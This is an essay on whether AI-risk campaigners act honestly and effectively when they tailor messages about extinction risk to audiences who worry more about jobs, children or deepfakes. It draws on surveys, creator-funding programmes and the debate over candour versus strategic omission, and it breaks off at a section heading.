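# The ethics of tailoring AI-risk messages to how worried an audience already is

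## What tailoring an AI-risk message involves

Some AI researchers, and a growing number of campaigners, think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans. This possibility is usually called extinction risk. Many writers instead say "existential risk" or "x-risk", which also covers other permanent disasters, such as a lasting loss of human control over the future. When most people worry about AI, they think of near-term harms, which exist now or are close, such as job loss, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children. People who take extinction risk seriously therefore have to decide what to say to those who do not. Tailoring means changing a message to suit its audience. Advocates disagree about how much tailoring is honest and whether it works.

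Nora, an invented advocate, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 30%. In one week, she tells a worried parent about teenagers who confide in chatbots and explains which phone settings to change. She talks to a trade union branch about automation and asks members to bargain over it. She talks to a legislator about national security and a draft bill on testing AI systems. She gives her 30% estimate only to an AI researcher, and they spend an hour discussing whether present training methods can give a system the goals its developers intend. Nothing she says is false, but she has changed six things between audiences, and an objection to changing one of them may not apply to another.

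Vocabulary is the least controversial of the six. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, told a gathering of video makers in Berkeley that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building better AI systems) and "mesa-optimizers" (roughly, trained systems that have picked up goals of their own) mean nothing to outsiders. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he tries to express the same belief without jargon when he talks to strangers in bars and airports, telling them "I think we might all die."

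Changing the order of topics is nearly as innocent, provided the audience stays to the end. Nora can open with the chatbot and discuss extinction twenty minutes later, and the parent will have heard both. But people who leave early, as happens especially online, hear only the first topic. Campaigners plan for this by making entry-point content, which is meant to be a person's first contact with AI risk and usually concerns a familiar harm. Some place it at the top of a funnel, a planned path from content that many people see to more demanding content and action that few people reach.

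The trouble starts with the choice of topics. If Nora never mentions extinction to the parent, the parent may go home thinking that chatbots are what worries Nora most. Nora would then have misled the parent, which means causing a false belief without saying anything false. The opposite of misleading is candour, which means telling an audience what one believes on the matter at hand, including what one thinks matters most. What candour requires therefore depends on what the matter at hand is. A paediatrician who answers a question about sleep doesn't have to give her views on nuclear war, and Nora might say that she likewise doesn't have to bring up extinction in a talk on phone settings. It would be hard to justify the same omission in a talk billed as "the dangers of AI".

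A speaker can change how confident she sounds without changing the topic. Nora could describe her 30% estimate as "a serious risk" to the legislator and tell the union that "some experts are worried." The second statement is true, but it hides that she is worried too. She may tone the number down because it lies outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public at a given time without being dismissed as extreme.

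Nora may also tailor the motive she gives for speaking to the union branch. Its members might want to know whether she came because she cares about their jobs or because she needs allies against a technology she thinks will kill everyone. Both could be true. But if she lets them believe only the first because she expects the second to put them off, critics would call this manipulation, meaning influence that works by bypassing or misusing a person's judgement (philosophers dispute the exact definition). One rough check is the publicity test: would the practice still work, and would people still accept it, if those it affects knew about it? Nora can apply it by imagining that the branch secretary has read her grant application.

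The last thing a communicator can tailor is the action she asks for. Campaigners use the term mobilisation for getting people to act on a concern, such as by signing a petition, voting or protesting. Asking different audiences for different actions is mostly harmless, since a legislator can introduce a bill but a parent can't. It becomes a problem when the communicator asks for more than her stated reason supports, as when a petition presented as a child-safety measure has a clause on its second page banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

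### Alarm and rigour

People who discuss these choices often have in mind graded messaging, in which less worried audiences get milder or simpler content and more worried audiences get more alarming or more rigorous content. This definition combines two largely unrelated scales. Alarm is how bad the message makes things sound, and rigour is how well the message would hold up if someone checked it.

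How alarming a message is and how carefully it is supported are separate matters. A leaflet that predicts modest job losses from a statistic nobody can trace is mild but careless. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, is a careful source with alarming findings. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, on present trends, at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The study's examples of catastrophic harm include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a financial crash could qualify. Repeating the 10% figure to a lay audience without explaining this keeps the alarm but loses most of the rigour. A speaker can also make a message more alarming without changing the evidence, as the YouTuber Drew Spartz did when he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in a video's title.

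An argument for giving newcomers milder content doesn't by itself justify giving them less careful content. Simple wording can still be careful. "Nobody knows how to make sure such a system does what we want, and some of the people building it think it could kill us" is plain English, and it claims no more than the speaker could back up.

### Disagreement among experts, other priorities among the public

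Experts disagree about the risk of extinction, so Nora has no consensus to report. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates these figures. The gap between the two suggests that a minority gave much higher estimates. Nora's estimate of 30% would be well above the typical respondent's, though she would not be alone in giving one that high.

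The argument intensified in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These different time frames and conditions mean the three numbers are not directly comparable. Nora's 30% also has no time limit, and a careful listener would ask for one. In a statement reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training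 AI from human feedback, gave no percentage but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Sceptics answered within days. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support such percentages and that a figure like 10% makes a guess look scientific. The tech critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, questioned the motive, arguing that stories of rogue AI bring in press coverage and impress investors, while the environmental damage done by the companies is the greater threat. Earlier in the year, The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

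That last report conflicts with the survey less than it seems to, because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely at some point and still reject talk of imminent danger. Unease about the pace of development is also more widespread than belief in doom. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. None of these surveys is a firm guide to expert opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that rewording a question can change the answers substantially. An advocate cannot honestly tell any audience that "the experts" have settled the matter in either direction.

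*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The Seismic Foundation, the group of marketing veterans behind the survey, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that extinction ranks last among the public's concerns about AI.

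Although AI risk ranked last among people's concerns, about 60% already said they were concerned about loss of control when pollsters asked them directly, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. After the September 2026 warnings, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the share of Americans who see such a risk at about two-thirds. The ranking dates from 2025 and may have changed since. Still, many people seem to agree that AI might destroy humanity but worry more about everyday problems such as paying the rent. Audiences also differ in how worried they are to begin with. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, people who had chosen to attend estimated the risk at 50.5% on average.

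### From persuading elites to reaching the public

For years few people in the field had to think about this, because they were not talking to the public. Wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously, and the people they supported went into AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. The silence was partly deliberate because, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains, many feared that public attention would start a race to build the systems they dreaded. They had some grounds for this fear, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which brought the worry about extinction to a wide readership, also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

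The change of strategy is recent and has relied largely on people who already have an online following. The Frame Fellowship, a residential programme in San Francisco for makers of AI-safety content, ran its first round from January to March 2026, with 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants. Frame Fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that they produced over 260 pieces and reached an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output in those weeks to AI's impact on society, but workplace automation counted as well as catastrophe, so a fellow could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction. A second round of 14 fellows ran from September to November 2026. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* describes one who set out to build a movement of parents, workers and veterans, and another who planned long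 technical explainers.

A programme like this can tailor its messages even if no one in it changes what they say to suit the audience. Janet Oganah, a fellow in the first round whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, posts about AI mainly in terms of work and jobs, and nothing suggests that she tells other audiences something else. If this counts as tailoring, it happens when someone decides which creators to support. Similarly, four different people could each have one of Nora's four conversations, and all of them could be candid.

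The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, funds creators directly. It had backed 30 projects by April 2026, and its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The terms in its *Digital Media Accelerator* require creators to disclose the support. Viewers therefore learn who paid, which helps, but not what the funder fears most. Since September 2026, FLI has favoured topics ranging from the industry's "race-to-replace" to scenarios in which humans lose control of AI.

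ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays for videos that explicitly mention extinction. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. ControlAI (2026) counts 14 such collaborations between December 2024 and January 2026, with creators who have over 20 million subscribers combined. It can also be closely involved in the content. For Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video*, which argues that future AI will pose a significant extinction risk, ControlAI's chief executive Andrea Miotti worked on the script and the organisation sent back many rounds of comments.

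Large audiences are evidently available for either kind of message. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has a video channel whose first two films, one about a scenario for the near future and one about a chatbot scandal, passed 10 million and 3 million views. The channel's team then decided that they had been "circling around the central message" and made a third film to set out the whole argument. Views are also cheap. In 2025 Mox, pitching its own creator fellowship, estimated that a dollar bought about two hours of viewing and called this "attention arbitrage". View counts cannot show whether that viewing changes anyone's mind.

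Opponents of AI regulation also campaign, and they have more money. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation from a site with ties to an industry watchdog, identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles, including some that attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no disclosure. The two camps' methods can look alike. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) reports secondhand that the pro-industry group Build American AI offered creators $5,000 for an optimistic post, while FLI spent $8 million on advertisements in which a mother talks about her child's suicide.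 If that account is right, FLI chose a near-term harm for its mass advertising, although it warns of extinction on its own website.

Advocates in Nora's position have defended three answers. Some say she should start from what each audience already worries about, and bring up extinction later or leave it to other people. Others say she should tell the parent, the union and the legislator everything she tells the researcher, including the risk of extinction. A third group says she may freely change the words, order and examples, so long as she tells every audience what she believes and what worries her most.

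## The case for starting from what people already worry about

People who advise Nora to start from each audience's own worries have one of two plans in mind. In the regulatory plan, the parent's worry about chatbots and the union's worry about jobs are enough, because public anger about such things will make governments regulate AI, and legislators can later widen the rules to cover worse dangers. The parent never has to believe in extinction risk. In the stepping-stone plan, Nora starts with the chatbot but hopes the parent will end up worried about extinction. She could give the same talk under either plan. The plans differ morally because in the first Nora offers the parent the safer chatbot the parent came for, whatever else the law later does, while in the second she tries to change the parent's mind about something the parent didn't ask about.

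### Building regulation from everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for the regulatory version. They begin with salience, meaning how high the public ranks an issue among the problems it cares about. When salience is low, they argue, lobbyists and officials shape policy more than voters do, and in the United States that favours a technology industry that wants few rules. So even if most people favour regulation in polls, some of them have to care enough to act. Three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced that kind of pressure, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this failure to three features of human psychology.

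One reason to start from what people already worry about is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, from social psychology, people who are made to think about dying defend their self-esteem and existing view of the world, often by dismissing the message. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would catch people's attention and then set off this defence.

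Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, while one that adds its starting amount every month grows only 13-fold. People's intuitive guesses tend to be closer to the smaller figure. Warnings about AI systems that build better AI systems involve repeated doubling, so a scenario in which everything changes within months strikes most people as unrealistic.

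The last barrier comes from the self-reference effect, which is people's tendency to remember information better, and engage with it more, when they can connect it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people have only *The Terminator* to go on, which makes the subject familiar but also makes it look like fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the three effects operate on messages about AI. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and, by their account, influenced opinion and policy. They reply that the subject was not remote from viewers' experience, because viewers knew about Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. That is plausible and consistent with the self-reference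 effect, but it weakens the claim about death. The film was full of death and still moved its audience, so reminders of death can't always make people turn away. If lack of experience is the main obstacle, it may shrink as people see more of what AI systems can do.

The paper recommends two themes in place of extinction. The first is jobs, where the worry goes beyond being out of work. American unemployment was only 4.2% at the time, and people in focus groups talked about respect and about being replaceable. But they rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaigner who talks about jobs therefore still has to explain why the problem needs a law.

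The other theme is children and relationships. Of the parents surveyed, 52% worried about their child becoming friends with an AI and 69% about their child having a romantic relationship with one. Parents gave these answers before the news coverage of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until such stories appeared in August 2025. In the paper's own test, messages on both themes did better than messages about extinction.

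Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank working with the Seismic Foundation, has since found that worry about jobs is more widespread in Sweden than in the five countries of the 2025 survey. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), says job loss is the event most likely to break up existing political loyalties and so give outsiders an opening. It urges campaigners to build their organisations before that happens.

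### Sorting the public into segments

Trippenbach and colleagues also advise on whom to address. They asked survey respondents to place themselves on a scale between two opposed statements, for fifteen such pairs. They then put the answers on a common scale, gave each country equal weight and ran a principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping questions with a set of uncorrelated scores. Without this step, five similar questions about civic life would count five times. The first three scores captured 49% of the variation in the answers.

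Next they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a blend of overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | mₖ, Cₖ)

Here x is one respondent's set of scores, πₖ is the share of the population in cluster k, and N is a bell-shaped distribution with centre mₖ and spread Cₖ. The model gives each respondent a probability of belonging to each cluster, and the researchers assigned everyone to their likeliest one. To decide how many clusters to use, they relied on the Bayesian information criterion:

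BIC = −2 ln L + q ln n

L measures how well the model fits the answers, q is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of respondents. A lower score is better, so an extra cluster has to improve the fit enough to make up for the added complexity. The researchers settled on twenty clusters.

Five of the twenty groups stood out because their members were more worried about AI, or thought their jobs were more exposed to it, and were also more willing than most to take civic action. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents all five as closest to advocacy. The later paper focuses on two of them. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, are keen users of AI and are more willing than average to let it manage their money. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World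 Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are somewhat older, better off and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about society and future generations, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

The method finds people who are already worried and already active. It can't show that a message about jobs or children would make them do more, because it sorts people by their answers and doesn't run an experiment. The paper's advice also suits the World Guardians rather poorly. More than half of them worry about AI making decisions in warfare and in politics, and they think about AI alongside climate change and other threats to everyone. A campaigner who relied on that description might raise the largest dangers with them early.

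### From a narrow harm to a wider law

This approach would reduce extinction risk only if the resulting laws reached beyond the harm that prompted them. Trippenbach and colleagues think they could. Public anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to compulsory safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. An agency with the staff and powers to test a chatbot for danger to teenagers could later test for other dangers. They compare this to environmental policy, where air quality, biodiversity and energy security were separate issues before they became one agenda. They call the analogy "a heuristic, not a prediction", and concede that a campaign might win only age limits and content warnings, or provoke a backlash against a supposed moral panic.

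The Swedish survey gives this hope some support. Respondents were mostly concerned about work, security and trust, yet they preferred developer liability, emergency stops and independent pre-release evaluation to compensation afterwards. But rules with the same name can serve quite different purposes. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm reveals little about whether a more capable system would deceive its developers, and an age limit has no effect on a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

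*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder new to the field, cites a British precedent, the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about self-harm and suicide online. Her father spoke publicly about what Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner later found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death. The post argues that attention then moved from bad content to bad design, and that parents who had been asking how to supervise a child began asking who had built the product and what the company stood to gain.

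The Online Safety Act that followed went well beyond one kind of content on one platform. It requires companies to moderate content and check ages, and it lets the regulator, Ofcom, extend its codes of practice without a new Act. The government has since added offences and brought AI chatbots within the law, after users of Grok generated intimate deepfakes of real people. The post sums up the pattern as "Narrow harms open wide doors" and gives California as another example, where anger about the misuse of personal data led to a privacy law that about twenty states have copied.

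The founder cares at least as much about how such laws survive as about how they begin. Opponents of the Online Safety Act collected more than half a million signatures for its repeal, Wikipedia took the government to court, and teenagers use VPNs to get round the age checks. Parliament kept the Act and tightened it. In the post, the founder credits this to cross-party public support for child safety, and concludes more generally that money prevails while a policy is technical and obscure, but votes can outweigh it once the policy might decide an election.

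This account slightly oversimplifies the history. The bill was already before Parliament when the coroner reached that conclusion in September 2022, so the finding could have added pressure but could not have started the process. More importantly, the Act has expanded from some harms that online services do to their users to other, similar harms. Rules for the most powerful AI systems would have to go much further, covering how companies train and test models before anyone uses them. The post calls the overlap between the two kinds of regulation its "least proven" claim.

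Recent American laws also count against the view that the narrow harm has to come first. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and, in the same session, SB 53, which makes leading AI developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. New York signed a law on frontier AI that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with a requirement for annual independent audits. These states addressed the larger danger directly, without waiting for a child-safety law to be broadened. The founder could reply that such laws will need defenders, since a presidential order has set up a task force to sue states over their AI rules. That would make public support important for keeping the laws, but the founder would have to give up the claim that only a narrow harm can get them passed.

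The post also adds a psychological barrier that it wrongly credits to Trippenbach and colleagues, which is that stories need a victim to rescue and extinction leaves nobody to save. Their third barrier is the lack of personal experience. The post's idea may still be sound, because a parent can imagine protecting one child from one app, but it is much less obvious what the parent could do about superintelligence.

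According to the post, the public should make the issue impossible to ignore, and experts should write the rules. That is a sensible way to draft laws, but it leaves a moral question open. Suppose the union branch marches for job protection and the experts use the momentum to pass a testing regime designed mainly for extinction risk. The members may be glad of it, but they may also feel that their support was used to pass somebody else's bill. The regulatory version is easiest to defend when the law does what the marchers asked for and also provides the wider protection.

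### The case for a coalition

Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety campaigners will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with other constituencies. He said the protests that draw crowds will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy calls these issues symptoms of a deeper problem, which he thinks is a small group of investors and executives who concentrate power in their companies and answer to nobody. If he is right, the union member and the extinction campaigner have the same opponent and can work together without either misrepresenting their own concerns.

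His other argument comes from the community organising rule that the people most affected should be at the centre. McCoy defends the rule on practical grounds, because those people will fight hardest. Akshyae Singh, co-founder of the Frame Fellowship, defends it on moral grounds. Singh, who grew up in India, objects that a field made up of a few similar people can't claim to be solving the problem for everyone else. On this view, graduates who can't find work and women whose faces appear in deepfakes should help decide what the movement is for. The research group Social Change Lab, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, likewise suggested that movements could press companies and governments to deal with "multiple existing and emerging concerns".

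More than 800 community groups in 49 American states oppose data-centre projects, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which says that "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." These groups can be allies, but only to a limited extent, because most of them object to the noise and to the water and electricity the buildings use. A town that defeats a data centre has achieved its goal and may stop campaigning, while the company looks for another site.

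Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, agrees that a successful movement would have to tap into feelings about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies, but he draws the opposite conclusion in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. Such a movement would have to "paint with a fairly broad brush" and could not be built around careful policy ideas. Transformer reports that he worries it would become an "omnicause", a campaign about everything, and drop extinction risk. A badly run movement could also damage the experts' credibility, which he counts among the field's best assets.

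McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the law will reflect whichever organised groups take part. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* agrees with Leicht in advising against a popular movement devoted to AI safety alone, but it treats a broader movement as necessary.

Leicht's objection is strongest against campaigns that have kept quiet about extinction. When a bill reaches its final negotiations, someone will offer to keep the child-safety clauses and drop the ones about dangerous capabilities. Supporters who joined over child safety and never heard why the other clauses are there have no reason to object. A coalition is better able to keep the bill intact if its members know one another's reasons for supporting it, even if most of them care mainly about their own part.

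### Near-term harms as steps towards extinction risk

John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction risk, belongs to the same coalition but has a further aim. "My primary concern is x-risk," he told Transformer, adding that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He wants campaigners to seek out anyone worried about their children, their job or the data centre behind the school. McCoy could be satisfied with a union that never thinks about extinction, whereas Sherman sees the union's concern as a way to lead people towards the issue of extinction.

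Luc Brinkman has given the most detailed account of such a path. He founded Lens Academy, which runs online courses on the risks of superintelligence, and wrote *Stop Chasing Views* (2026) after advising a group of video makers. He starts from the premise that a video reduces extinction risk only through what its viewers go on to do, such as voting differently, giving money or changing career. His formula for a creator's impact is the number of views multiplied by the impact per view, so a viewer who comes away terrified but changes nothing adds zero.

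Brinkman describes three ways creators can make people worry about extinction. The first is to talk about extinction throughout, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does. The second is to start with something viewers already fear, such as deepfakes or unemployment, and then move on to extinction. The third is to build a following on an unrelated subject and mention AI safety now and then, which might spread the concern beyond one political camp or type of person.

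He spends the most time on the move from everyday fears to extinction, where he disagrees with the regulatory version of the case. He is "not particularly convinced" that attention to familiar harms is useful in itself, as some people think. He argues that if extinction is the problem, creators have to find a way to get people to care about it. They could make the transition within a few minutes of one video, or alternate introductory videos with more demanding ones, much as 80,000 Hours did with its third film. Different creators could also divide the work, as long as viewers of the gentler channel become more likely to watch the other.

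Brinkman warns creators against making more and more introductory videos just because they will nearly always get more views than videos about extinction. In his funnel, the wide top exists only to supply the narrow bottom. Creators who change subject should even expect to lose some followers. *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok* similarly argues that short clips can bring in people who will later watch or listen to long interviews, but it also treats broad public awareness as a benefit in itself.

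Brinkman's most developed proposal is a free half-hour course for people afraid of losing their jobs. A video about automation would link to the course and promise that it will help them avoid being replaced. The course would teach how AI works, how companies automate tasks, how AI might come to control machines in the physical world, and how feedback loops and competition speed all of this up. Learners could then judge which jobs will go first and choose accordingly, so the course would deliver what it promised. They would also have learned most of the premises of the argument for extinction risk. The last part would extend the same trends to the conclusion that humans will lose control and probably die. Learners worried by this could sign up for a full course of about 25 hours, and Brinkman hopes they would then take action.

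The deepfake quiz is quicker than the course. A video about deepfakes would send viewers to a two-minute test of whether they can tell real pictures from fake ones. An AI-safety organisation would host the test on its website, where it could collect viewers' email addresses and send them longer material. He argues that people can't think hard about anything on an app that shows them a new clip every minute, so someone has to get them off the app first. He describes this process with words including "capture" and "lure". The quiz is less relevant than the course to the material it leads to, because spotting a fake photograph doesn't teach anyone why an AI system might escape human control.

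Outreach can also start from hope. *elteerkers's quick takes* describes a free course from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with future technologies. Newcomers to the course imagine good futures with AI, as an "accessible gateway" to subjects such as governance and alignment.

Brinkman isn't sure which of these routes work. He writes of alternating easy and demanding videos, "Whether this works well, I have no idea," and points out that he is neither a marketer nor a video maker. The measure he recommends to creators, the number of clicks that take viewers to a good next step, wouldn't settle this either, because he thinks creators needn't track what those viewers do later. A creator could score very well without moving anyone from worrying about a job to worrying about extinction.

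Meanwhile, his organisation's beginner course takes the direct route. Lens Academy's *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies* announces a six-week introduction based on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, with an AI tutor and a weekly group discussion, open to anyone. The announcement says the book works better on newcomers than on people already in the field. Its evidence is slight (one trial book club, and several applicants to another organisation's programme who mentioned the book). People who join a book club about human extinction have also already shown an interest in the subject.

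*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* reports a success that calls for the same caution. A video from a little-known YouTube channel, Siliconversations, promised a trick that "Could Stop AI From Killing You". It led to more than 2,000 emails to elected representatives from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views, but those viewers had chosen to click on that title. Examples like these show that some newcomers will engage with AI risk without starting from another worry, so the stepping-stone version still needs to be shown to work on people who would never have clicked.

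### Moral defences

Defenders of gentle openings often compare themselves to teachers. Nobody calls a medical lecturer dishonest for starting with cells instead of brain surgery. This is a good defence of presenting ideas in a certain order and in simple words. It fits the middle of Brinkman's job-loss course well, since someone who understands automation, feedback loops and competition is better able to judge the argument about extinction, and to reject it. Nora could use the same defence for showing the parent how a chatbot can follow its instructions literally and still do harm, if she means to explain later why that might matter more in a stronger system.

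But medical students know that they have enrolled in medicine, and they can read the syllabus and expect to reach surgery. Someone who signed up for half an hour of career advice has agreed to less. The comparison also only justifies starting with topics that people need in order to understand what follows, and there may be few of those. *Simplify EA pitches to "Holy shit, x-risk"* argues that someone making a strange and complicated case should cut it down to as few claims as possible, and suggests that a chance of at least 1% that AI causes extinction within the speaker's lifetime is enough for most purposes. People can examine that claim without learning about deepfakes, so the comparison doesn't justify starting with deepfakes just because they are familiar.

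A second defence is that the near-term harms are real. Children confide in chatbots and people lose work, so an advocate who says so is telling the truth about something that deserves attention. This is the strongest argument for the regulatory version, because a law that protects children is worth having even if superintelligence never arrives. It also supports the stepping-stone version, as long as the job-loss course gives useful advice about jobs.

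However, a campaign could describe a real death accurately and still mislead its audience about the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories such as Adam Raine's partly because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They acknowledge that his case may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are, but they still consider such stories useful, however rare the harm. A harm can also be real without being the speaker's reason for talking about it. Nora might ask herself whether she would still support the chatbot bill if she learned it would do nothing about extinction. If she would, the harm to children is one of her own reasons; otherwise, it is only the parent's.

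Respect for listeners' priorities supports a different kind of restraint. The union asked Nora to talk about automation, its members know more than she does about their working lives, and she has no special right to replace their agenda with hers. Singh's complaint about who gets a say supports this view. Respect justifies answering the question the audience asked and working for their goals alongside them, but it would also oblige Nora to accept their goals when they conflict with hers. Suppose the branch wins an agreement that protects every member's job, while the company goes on training more powerful systems as fast as before. An advocate who respected the members' priorities would count that as a success, even if someone who saw the branch only as a means to another goal would not. Members who want their priorities respected also have a reason to want the information Nora is holding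 back, because they can't decide that jobs matter more than extinction if nobody has told them there is a case for worrying about extinction.

The last defence appeals to the stakes. If Nora's 30% is anywhere near right, even a small improvement in the odds could save an enormous number of lives, and worrying about the wording of a quiz looks self-indulgent. Most people accept some version of this reasoning. An adult who coaxes a frightened child out of a burning house by promising ice cream has done nothing wrong, even if there is no ice cream. The excuse works because the fire is real, the promise is likely to get the child out, and there is no time for anything better. But Nora's listeners are adults, experts disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, and the inventor of the most detailed funnel doesn't know whether it would work. She may also have a better option, since Lens Academy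 can invite beginners to a course on extinction by telling them that it is one. High stakes give her a strong reason to find out which messages work, and would make it a serious mistake to spend the available time on one that keeps people's attention on job loss and never moves it to extinction.

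## The case for telling every audience the full concern

People who believe in candour think that once Nora and the parent have dealt with the phone settings, Nora should say that she worries most about AI killing everyone. They think she should tell the union and the legislator too. Some think keeping quiet is wrong, some think it doesn't work, and many think both. Nora could accept either view without the other, since she might think silence is honest but useless, or dishonest but very effective.

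### Hiding a belief as a kind of lie

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a 2023 essay by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, makes the harshest moral argument for telling every audience the full concern. Leahy and Alfour say they kept hearing safety researchers, investors and politicians reason that it would be best to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), but that nobody would agree to this, so they should campaign for something feasible. People who reason this way keep their more extreme view private because admitting it would lose them influence, but they take care never to say anything false. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because they hold that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false has lied, whatever the intention and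 however it feels.

Leahy and Alfour's main example is the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to add safeguards or pause once its models reach certain dangerous abilities. By their account, many safety researchers loudly praised these policies while privately thinking that a saner world would already have stopped. Outsiders concluded that the researchers saw an acceptable way to carry on. When Leahy and Alfour then argued for a halt, people told them that most of the field disagreed.

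On this account, tactical silence harms other advocates as well as the listener. Suppose a hundred people advise a legislator over a year, and sixty of them privately want a halt but only five say so. The legislator will reasonably conclude that a halt is a fringe idea, and the next adviser to propose one will look like a crank. That is why Leahy and Alfour tell people who feel trapped by the Overton window that what they say helps set it.

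The most popular reply to their post objected to the word "lying". The critic wrote that people do not normally use it for keeping quiet. They might say "misleading" or, at a stretch, "lie by omission", and it is far from obvious that omissions are as bad as false statements. Calling both "lies" forces the other side to defend something that sounds indefensible before anyone has discussed whether it is.

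Alfour answered in a follow-up post, where he defines a lie as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong, either about the world or about what the speaker believes. Omission, misdirection and even honest carelessness can qualify. He accepts that lies are sometimes harmless, as in a bluffing game, and sometimes right, as when a murderer at the door asks where your friend is. He calls someone a "liar" if they regularly misinform people.

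This makes the position consistent, but it also makes the accusation much weaker. If a lie can be accidental, harmless or right, then proving that Nora has lied doesn't prove that she has done anything wrong. Alfour still has to explain why this kind of lie is bad. He says people can't coordinate against a danger to everyone unless they know what the best-informed people think of it. That may well be true, but it is a claim about consequences, and the moral argument was supposed to hold even if honesty had bad results.

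The argument is better without the disputed word. Misleading the parent about something this serious needs a very good excuse. Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is as bad as lying, but this version of the argument only assumes that misleading is bad.

It also requires less of Nora than "tell everyone everything". The same critic pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 without being dishonest, as long as they don't hide that they want $20. Nora can likewise support a testing bill she considers too weak. She misleads the legislator only if he leaves believing she thinks the bill is enough, and she could prevent that by telling him in one sentence that she doesn't.

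### Whether the silent are hiding anything

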